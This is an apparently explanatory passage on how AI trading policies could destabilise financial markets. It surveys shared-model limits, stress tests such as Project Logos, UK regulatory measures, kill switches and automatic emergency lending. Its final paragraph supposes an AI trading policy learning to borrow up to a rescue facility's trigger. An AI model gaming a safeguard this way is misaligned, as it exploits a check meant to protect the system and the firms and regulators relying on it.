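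Limits on shared models aim to make policies less similar, rather than to make their positions smaller. A regulator could stop one AI company from serving most of the market, which would contain the damage from that company's mistakes, but some firms would have to use a model they consider worse. Tests by Ross and colleagues suggested that the gain in variety may also be small. Danielsson adds that freely downloadable models don't solve the problem, because their developers train them on much the same data.

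Varying the policies' risk rules looks more promising, since in Kohli's simulation it reduced market-wide selling far more than splitting up the dominant AI company did. It would do little harm in calm periods because the rules rarely trigger then.

Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, argues against uniform limits on volatility or trading volume because different types of agents cause stress that varies in frequency and duration. In simulations, agents that followed the crowd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but longest. However, a regulator would first have to tell these types of agents apart. The evidence also comes from a pilot with three cryptocurrencies.

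Regulators could also test many AI policies together before a crisis. An ordinary stress test gives each firm a fixed scenario and measures its losses, so it leaves out the losses the firms would cause each other. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements started *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to try to include those losses by studying language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The central banks plan to compare the models with simple rule-based traders, find out what makes the models act alike, and test ways to change their behavior under stress.

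Such a test would cover the part of the problem that no firm can see by itself, but it would be hard to run. Firms would have to let regulators use their policies, and the results could go out of date whenever a firm retrained its policy. If the test included only calm conditions, or left out the firms' debts, a dangerous group of policies could pass.

### How a safeguard creates a new calm

If a safeguard works, the years after its introduction will be calmer, and the next policies will be trained on data from those years. Suppose a new rule halves volatility from 10% to 5%, while the expected excess return stays at 4%. With risk aversion of 2, the standard position rule raises the desired position from 2 to 8. A fixed cap of 3 would still limit positions, but every policy would be at the cap, and their owners would have evidence that it was costing them money. If the regulator then relaxed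 the cap, the market could end up more fragile than before.

A result from Brunnermeier and Sannikov gives this objection some formal support. They find that insurance against extreme losses must fully restore the experts' finances. If it restores them only partly, the effect resembles a fall in exogenous risk, and endogenous risk persists, as in the volatility paradox.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that depend on measured risk, because they loosen when they succeed in reducing it. It is weaker against a cap that stays in place, or training data that keep their invented crises even when the market is calm. It also doesn't show that safeguards are useless, since a large fall in exogenous risk still reduced the time spent in crisis in the same model.

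### What regulators had adopted by late 2026

Several rules already apply to AI in British finance, though regulators designed most of them with other risks in mind. In 2023, before the recent growth in AI agents, the Bank of England issued principles that banks must follow to manage the risk of their models. According to Breeden, the Bank wrote them for any technology but deliberately included points relevant to AI. They include testing and independent checks, which could help a bank notice that its data contain no crisis.

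A second set of rules, published in November 2024, lets regulators oversee outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules could cover an AI developer, but by April 2026 the British Treasury had designated no companies. The Treasury Committee had asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Because the rules deal with supplier failures, they would not directly address a model that works normally but leads all its users to sell.

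The UK also has the kind of buffer that Brunnermeier and Sannikov recommend. Banks build up extra capital in ordinary times, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can release it in a downturn. The committee kept this buffer at 2% in the autumn, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The buffer applies to banks, but much of the leverage in the earlier cases belonged to hedge funds. According to the Bank's November report, hedge fund leverage is still high by historical standards.

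Other measures were proposals or research:

- In June 2026, Breeden said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, as Seers (2026) reported.
- The Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI. In reply, Breeden pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and to its work with other countries on simulating when AI agents trade as a herd.
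- The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries, proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI. The FSB (2026) calls them a menu that firms could apply. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* gives October 2026 as the expected date of the final report.
- An International Monetary Fund (IMF) article on interest.co.nz calls for stronger oversight and more coordination between authorities, mainly in response to cyberattacks that use AI.
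- Brunnermeier proposed keeping some markets separate so that people could still run them if AI agents became impossible to understand. His paper for a central bankers' conference in August, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), also recommends simpler rules for central banks.

The FSB's practices address how each firm manages its own AI. They could reduce mistakes such as training on too short a sample, but a well-managed firm can still harm others. The circuit breakers and herding simulations are more relevant to the problem of many policies acting together.

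How urgent this is depends on how much authority firms have given AI. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, found that 80% of firms completing the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee concluded that use of AI agents in the most important parts of the system was still limited, and asked for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

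### Crises faster than regulators

Danielsson and the economist Andreas Uthemann doubt that regulators working at human speed can contain a crisis among AI systems. They argue that AI could make the financial system either more or less stable, depending partly on how severe a shock is and what objectives firms give their AI (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024).

They start from the idea that financial firms seek profit on almost every day, but care only about survival when they might fail. An AI system will hold its assets or buy more after a modest shock, which steadies the market, but it will try to sell before everyone else if the firm's survival is in doubt. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Of the banks exposed to it, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura sold later and lost $5.5 billion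 and $2.87 billion.

In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will reduce day-to-day volatility but make extreme movements more likely. They also predict that crises that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. If day-to-day volatility does fall, later policies would be trained on calm samples that mislead them. However, the simulations described earlier gave little support to the idea that similar AI traders make ordinary days calmer.

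They also describe what they call wrong-way risk. People trust AI more as it performs well in normal times, but it has learned least about the rare events in which it matters most. The authorities may not be able to correct this. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out that the data that would reveal growing fragility usually arrive too late. Before 2008, nobody collected some of the necessary data, and the law prevented regulators from combining much of the rest. If supervisors use the same AI models as banks, they may miss the same dangers and be reassured when their results match the banks' results.

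A kill switch might not help much either. In a 2025 presentation, *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson argues that firms can't simply turn off AI systems they depend on, and that doing so might cause more disruption than leaving them on. This objection applies more strongly to shutting down the AI than to halting trading, which exchanges already do. Even a trading halt has limits, since a fund still owes its lenders when the market reopens.

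Danielsson and Uthemann would prefer regulators to act faster. They propose that supervisors connect their own AI directly to banks' AI systems to test how those systems would respond to a shock, and record which models firms use and who supplies them. They also suggest emergency lending that starts automatically. Danielsson reasons that an AI system is more likely to sell if it predicts that help will not arrive in time, so slow support can make a crisis more likely. The FRAIL experiments are consistent with this, since bank runs were less common when depositors could make binding commitments to stay.

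Automatic lending would bring back a problem that Minsky described, because firms that expect a rescue have less reason to keep reserves. As a partial answer, Brunnermeier and Sannikov suggest giving support in proportion to each firm's remaining equity, so that the most cautious firms receive the most. But any automatic facility needs a published or discoverable trigger, and an AI policy could learn to borrow up to the point where it would be rescued.
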